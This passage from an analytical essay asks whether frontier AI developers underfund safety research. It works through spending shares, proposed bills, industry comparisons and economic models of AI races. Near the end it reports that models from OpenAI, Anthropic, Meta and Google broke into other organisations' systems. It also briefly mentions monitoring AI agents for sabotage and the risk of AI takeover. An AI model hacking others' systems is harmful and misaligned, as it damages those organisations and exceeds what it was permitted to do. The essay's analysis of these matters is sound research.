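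The bill's effect would depend on how it measured research. Anthropic's safety share was an estimated 2.2 to 4.0% of its staff and about 6% of its research compute, so a 5% minimum could require it to increase that share if the law counted staff, but not if it counted compute.

Other bills would require particular precautions. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several in Congress. The Frontier Act would require audits and let the government license independent assessors, while the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain ways to shut their systems down. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would require risk testing, published safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The summary mentions no minimum for spending. Spending does affect which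 companies the bill would cover. Under Anthropic's framework, it would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Such rules would increase safety spending mostly under the middle definition. A company that must pass an audit will pay for tests and paperwork, but it has no new reason to study problems that auditors don't yet know how to test for. A spending minimum could get companies to study those problems, but it would also reward them for relabelling existing work as safety research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a conditional approach instead of a fixed share. If automated AI research crossed a set risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources out of the risky activities and into either making that research safer, which would add to safety spending,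 or spreading existing AI more widely, which would not.

### Nuclear power, aviation and medicines

People often compare AI with older industries that can kill many people at once. Olson argues in her column that nobody deployed nuclear energy, aviation or pharmaceuticals as fast as AI with so little insight into the safety work, which in AI's case looks modest. She says those industries built their safety regimes over decades, often after catastrophic failures, but gives no figures for what they spend on safety.

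Medicines are the easiest of the three to estimate, because companies must test a drug on people before they can sell it. The economist Joseph DiMasi and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that companies spent about $1.4 billion directly on each new drug that won approval, including spending on drugs that failed. About $965 million of that, or 69%, paid for trials in people. Critics have questioned the estimate because it relies on confidential data from ten drug companies.

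Even if the 69% figure is right, it is far too high to use as a safety share, because trials also test whether the drug works. The small first trials, which mainly test safety, cost about $25 million on average for each drug tested, compared with about $255 million for the large final trials. The final trials also check for side effects, so the safety share is larger than the first trials' share alone, but no accounting rule determines how much larger.

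Almost none of this spending resembles catastrophic-risk safety research. A drug trial produces evidence about one product, and the company pays for it because it can't legally sell the product otherwise. The closest equivalent in AI is testing a model before release, which falls under the middle definition. A narrow figure for medicines would be the total spent on research into why drugs harm people, much of which happens in universities.

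Safety spending is harder to separate from other spending in aviation and nuclear power, because engineers build much of the safety into the design. An airliner's second engine lets it land if the first one fails, but it also provides thrust on every flight. A reactor's containment building exists only for safety, but its cost is part of the cost of the plant. An estimate for either industry could be small or very large, depending on whether it included only inspections and certification or also a share of construction and maintenance.

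A better-defined comparison is the level of risk that regulators accept. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure for each hour an aircraft flies. As an example for AI, it suggests limiting each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover to an average of about 1% a month. Spread evenly over the hours in a month, that is nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a far worse outcome. The two limits aren't strictly equivalent, since the aviation limit applies to each aircraft and thousands are in the air at once, but the gap is so wide that the difference in units hardly matters.

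Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to make a safety case, as companies do for aircraft and medical devices, but they don't use those industries' budgets as a benchmark. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence that a system will stay within agreed limits. AI developers can't yet make one as well as aircraft makers can. Bengio and colleagues note that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. Someone has to invent better tests before anyone can require companies to pass them. AI may therefore need to spend more on research relative to compliance than a mature industry does, so copying the ratio from aviation or medicine could set the research budget too low.

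### Comparisons by number of people

Readers of McAleese's 2025 post compared his estimate of 1,100 people working in AI safety with workforces in other fields. One cited an official figure of 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in the UK in 2023, more than 600 times McAleese's worldwide estimate for AI safety. The same reader cited a United Nations figure of 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide.

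These official figures cover a different kind of work from AI safety research. The British definition includes protecting the environment in general, and both totals include people who build, install and run equipment. Customers pay for much of that work because they want the electricity, whether or not it helps the climate. A like-for-like comparison would be between AI safety researchers and the climate scientists and engineers developing new energy technology, or between everyone whose work makes AI products safer and everyone in green jobs. Either gap would be much smaller than 600 to one.

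McAleese replied that the answer depends on which project you pick. His examples ranged from the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 FTEs, to the law of gravitation, with one (Isaac Newton). The Apollo figure usually refers to the number of people working on the programme at its peak, not to total FTEs over its life. Most of them worked for contractors, and many were building rockets and spacecraft rather than doing research.

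He then listed historical challenges that he thought were more similar to AI safety because they were technical, fairly recent and focused on a specific problem. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. If that means 3,000 people, it is about five times his count of 604 technical safety researchers. He got the staff numbers from ChatGPT with web search, so they should be checked against each project's own records before anyone relies on them. Only large errors would change his conclusion, though, because he needed only the rough size of each project.

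The choice of projects is a bigger problem, because a list of famous technical achievements tends to leave out efforts of the same size that failed. Such a list can show that a few thousand people are sometimes enough, but not how often. Another reader objected that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Apollo's engineers also had a fixed destination, while safety researchers have to study models that change every few months, so a group large enough to understand this year's systems may be too small for next year's.

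## Whether the gap shows that safety research is underprovided

Safety research is underprovided if spending one more dollar on it would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. It could therefore be underprovided even if it gets half of a company's budget, or adequately provided at 1%. Even if a few thousand people can solve a hard technical problem, that doesn't show that AI companies should pay for more safety researchers.

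### What a company gains and what the world gains

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop people who haven't paid from benefiting. A lower risk of AI catastrophe meets both conditions. Safety research fits the definition less well, because a company can keep a safety method secret from its rivals, but everyone benefits if the method makes that company's own models less dangerous.

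The economist Paul Samuelson gave the condition for the efficient amount of a public good. For a society of n people, it is:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A company that cares only about its own profit funds safety research until its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. It ignores the benefit to everyone else, so it normally stops too early.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, and $1 million of research would reduce its probability by one in ten million. The world's expected gain is $10 million. The company funding the research can lose no more than its own value, which for Anthropic was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News. A company of that size would expect to gain at most $130,000, which is too little to justify spending $1 million. If the research reduces the probability by only one in a billion, the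 world's expected gain is $100,000, so the research isn't worth funding even for the world as a whole.

| | One in ten million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | $1 million | $1 million |
| World's expected gain | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Company's expected gain | $130,000 | $1,300 |
| Worth funding for the world? | Yes | No |
| Worth funding for the company? | No | No |

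The company turns the project down in both cases. If it spends $50 million on other safety work and $1 billion on capabilities, an outsider sees a ratio of 1 to 20 in both, but safety research is underprovided only in the first case.

With these values, the world should fund any $1 million project that lowers the probability by more than one in 100 million, but the company funds it only if the reduction is more than one in 1.3 million. Cooperation between developers would help, but not enough in the first case, because five companies of this size would together gain $650,000, less than the cost. Including the harm to the company's own staff adds little. At $10 million per life, a value US agencies commonly use, the lives of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are valued at $53 billion, about 4% of the company's value.

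### The argument from the gap, premise by premise

The argument that the spending gap shows underprovision needs five premises:

1. Frontier developers spend far less on catastrophic-risk safety research than on capabilities research.
2. Most of the benefit of that safety research goes to people outside the company that pays for it.
3. Each company stops spending when one more dollar would bring it less than a dollar.
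4. Philanthropists and governments don't make up the difference.
5. At today's level of spending, one more dollar of safety research would bring society more than a dollar of benefit.

The evidence supports reasonably well the premise that frontier AI companies spend far more on other research than on safety. Anthropic seems to spend about 5% of its research budget on safety under a fairly broad definition, and no evidence suggests that its rivals spend several times more. But the gap alone doesn't show that safety research is underprovided, just as spending far more on a house than on smoke alarms doesn't show that the owner needs more alarms.

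The second premise is plausible for any research that mainly lowers the risk of a catastrophe. In the worked example, the company receives 1.3% of the benefit. The premise is weaker for research that also improves a product, because the company can charge customers for the improvement.

If the second and third premises held exactly, they would be enough on their own to show that safety research is underprovided. The last dollar a company spent on it would return a dollar to the company and also benefit other people, so society would gain from more spending, whatever the ratio to capabilities research. But the third premise doesn't hold exactly, because Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' interests, so it might spend more on safety than profit alone would justify.

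A company can also profit from safety research at someone else's expense. Suppose its last $1 million of interpretability work brings it $1,000 by lowering the risk of catastrophe and $999,000 by attracting engineers who would otherwise have joined a rival. With the values in the worked example, the lower risk is worth about $77,000 to the world. If the company's gain from hiring is the rival's loss, the company recovers its $1 million, but the world gets only about $77,000 of benefit for that spending.

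The fourth premise depends on how much research is worth doing. An unofficial wiki estimates outside funding at $300–550 million for 2025, but nobody can tell whether that fills the gap without knowing how large the gap should be.

People who argue from the ratio usually don't state the fifth premise. Head counts and budget shares can't be used to test it, because they measure what a company spends, not what the next dollar would achieve. If the premise is true, safety research is underprovided by definition, and the argument doesn't need the other four.

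Good results from past research don't establish the fifth premise either. Suppose a company's first $100 million of safety research lowers the probability of the $100 trillion loss by one in 10,000. The world's expected gain is $10 billion, or $100 for every dollar spent. The next $100 million might do as well, or it might pay for variations on the same experiments and lower the probability by one in ten million, which would return 10 cents on the dollar.

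Researchers could measure part of the return on safety research. For example, they could test whether $10 million of work on monitoring halved the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor missed. Estimating how much this reduced the probability of catastrophe would still require guessing how often AI agents attempt sabotage and how much harm they could do.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

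In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes values for the missing numbers. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so he asks whether similar spending would make sense.

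In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a fixed period. The remaining risk after spending x is:

risk(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 years of average consumption, and places no value on future generations.

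The baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5 |

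Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, such as a risk between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The baseline seems to contain a mistake that makes these percentages too high. By Jones's calculation, people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the risk that money can remove. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, so the cost is nearly four times the benefit. The model appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

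If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the median estimates Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. So his case for large spending still holds after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than his baseline assumes.

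The effectiveness of the spending matters even more for safety research, and Jones had little evidence for estimating it. If $1 million has a proportional share of the effect he assumes for spending a year's GDP, it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 12 billion, roughly 1,200 times less than the one in ten million in the first case of the worked example. But the effect may not be proportional to spending. If the best ideas come first, the first few billion dollars could reduce the risk far more than the model implies.

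Jones also doesn't specify what the money buys. He draws a comparison with a pandemic in which people reduced the risk mainly by shutting down much of the economy. Spending in his model could include slower AI development or defences against engineered viruses, as well as research. So his percentages can't be compared directly with frontier developers' research budgets.

He still thinks the direction is clear. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, uses the same result to argue that AI safety needs over 1,000 times its present funding (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The post gives a range of 1–8% of GDP, or $290 billion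 to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. It treats everything a society might do to address the risk as part of the budget for safety work.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk of doom. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of GDP, so they conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But the 10% is what the planner would pay to remove the danger with certainty. The gap alone doesn't show that safety research is underprovided, because that also depends on how much additional spending would reduce the risk.

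*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a finding by Gordon and Loeb, from information security, that under broad assumptions a company should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, and often far less. A 1% chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $1 trillion, so the limit for the world would be about $370 billion. For a company worth $1.3 trillion with a 1% chance of losing all its value, the limit would be about $4.8 billion. Both limits are well above current estimates of safety spending, but they are maximums, so they don't show that spending should rise. The right amount again depends on what the next dollar achieves.

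### What competition does to safety spending

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that firms in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. The market for general-purpose AI has all these features. The report acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment by AI companies were lacking. Several economists have since modeled the AI race, but their results follow from the models' assumptions rather than from data on real companies.

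*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom for everybody. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well try to win.

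Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race between three companies numerically. Each company chooses how much of its compute goes to capabilities research. In choosing, it takes into account only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, but it gets the full benefit of better odds of winning. Safety starts at 5% of compute, and racing companies put 50% into capabilities research. The next table shows what happens when every company raises its safety share, both in a race and under a common rule that sets the same capabilities research share for all three.

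| Safety's share of compute | Capabilities share in a race | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The fifth premise needs this kind of information. In the model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% lowers the risk in a race by 1.5 percentage points for each added point of compute. Raising it from 10% to 25% lowers the risk by 0.9 for each added point, which is still a large reduction. But Gan had to assume how well safety research works, in this case that quadrupling safety's share of compute makes companies learn about safety 1.5 times as fast. The 75% risk is an input from the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. In the last row, research and safety take all the compute and leave none for customers. A real company couldn't keep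 that up, but the model gives companies no reward for serving customers.

Better safety research can also make companies race faster. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 31.6% if the companies kept the same research share. But they speed up because progress is less dangerous, so the risk falls only to 44%. In the cases Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the gain. One company slowing down alone achieves only 27% of what a common rule at the same research share would. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to reduce risk only if its audits increase or improve safety work, since it sets no limit on speed.

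*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Both risk losing all their future profits if capabilities get too far ahead of safety. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and each holds back out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible. Holding back is harder if the firms can hide their unreleased models from each other. Since safety progress in this model doesn't depend on spending, the paper is better evidence about when companies slow down than about how much research they should fund.

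Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may release a product too early to get ahead of rivals, or delay it so that they can learn from rivals' experiments without taking the risks themselves.

For everyday harms, competition can increase safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to an AI model and several businesses that use it to build competing products. The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the developer may spend too little because it can't collect the full value its safety work creates for them. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, but the result suggests that some commercially rewarded safety work may be underprovided too.

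People playing a simplified AI race behave in some of the ways these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This makes the race less likely to be only a product of economists' assumptions, though the players weren't running companies with boards and safety teams.

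### The case for underprovision

The benefits of safety research spread well beyond the company that funds it. A published method for detecting deception helps every developer and protects many people who will never buy an AI product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A catastrophe that began with the misuse of a stolen model could meet all three conditions.

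A company that spends six more weeks testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Some companies have also said that safety is behind where it should be. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's explanation that training the next generation of models would require better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support for Amodei's earlier call to slow down and give safety research time to catch up. A company normally has little to gain from telling customers that its safeguards aren't good enough, so these statements deserve some weight. However, Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government limits on AI development could protect the leading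 companies from competition. Safety could also lag behind capabilities for reasons that more money wouldn't fix.

Of these reasons, the spread of benefits is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on companies' motives or on the details of a model. It makes some underprovision likely unless most useful projects are already under way, but it doesn't show whether developers should spend 10% more on safety research or ten times as much.

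### Why the ratio is a poor guide

A capabilities idea often costs more to test than a safety idea. A new training method may need to be tested in several large runs, while researchers can test some monitoring methods on an existing model. If a company tests 100 ideas of each kind, at $10 million per capabilities idea and $1 million per safety idea, it spends ten times as much on capabilities. This cost difference explains less of the gap for work on the most capable models, because safety experiments on those models are expensive too.

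Other companies can also copy a safety method cheaply. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion on capabilities and repeat much of one another's work, because each wants its own leading model. A single $1 billion safety programme that publishes its results could serve all five. The industry would then spend $1 on safety for every $50 on capabilities, though each developer would have the results of a safety programme a tenth the size of its own capabilities budget. Easy copying lowers the total that the industry needs to spend on safety, but it also makes each company more inclined to let another one pay.

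Some safety research also speeds up progress in capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and made chatbots much easier to sell. More spending on work like this could leave the world no safer, or even less safe, if companies used the results to release more powerful models sooner. In that case, a larger safety budget would look better in a comparison but do less good than a smaller one spent on research with no commercial use.

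Good projects or people may be scarce. If only 50 researchers can lead a useful project on controlling advanced AI, doubling the budget may raise their pay or fund weaker projects, with little benefit even though the ratio was tiny. That would be a reason to train researchers first, which also costs money, so scarcity now doesn't show that society is spending the right amount. AI agents may ease the shortage where progress is easy to measure, but for now someone still has to choose the right problem.

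### What the 2026 reallocations suggest about incentives

The summer's security incidents gave companies a reason to protect themselves. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI later said it had moved 5–10% of its compute from training to safety, and Anthropic moved well over 100 technical staff to safety work. If the companies did this in response to the incidents, it fits the idea that a company spends more on safety when harm threatens its own systems, reputation or legal position.

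However, the companies may have learned that the danger was greater than they had thought. A company already spending the best amount for its own interests would still spend more after bad news. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion believed that a $1 million project would make the $100 trillion catastrophe less likely by one in ten million, and the incidents convince it that the reduction would be one in a million. Its expected gain rises from $130,000 to $1.3 million, so it now funds the project. It still turns down another $1 million project that lowers the probability by one in five million, which would bring the company $260,000 and the world $20 million. Safety research therefore remains underprovided even though private spending has risen.

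Developers also have less incentive to prevent harms that the public never hears about, because those harms damage the company much less. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies in May, and Google reported this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

The timing suggests that Anthropic wasn't simply responding to incidents. It had started moving engineers to security in April, before it reported any incidents, and according to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay either. Anthropic took a costly step that it described as voluntary, which is some evidence that it acts on more than immediate self-protection. But it could also have expected to benefit, since better security protects its most valuable asset and a reputation for caution may attract customers and regulators' goodwill.

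The reallocations do show that companies had useful work waiting and could find people to do it. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The tools had only recently made such searches cheap, so the number of fixes doesn't prove that Anthropic should have hired more security staff years earlier. The fixes also concern security, which the narrow definition excludes. Moving engineers to fix known kinds of flaws is easier than finding people who can invent a way to control a system more capable than themselves.

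Anthropic made its own changes and also asked for rules that would bind everyone. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training or release when safety hasn't kept up with a model's abilities. The models of competition predict such a request from a company that wants to slow down but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone. The University of Chicago quotes Bueno de Mesquita's view that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that wanted to keep smaller rivals out could make the same request, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.
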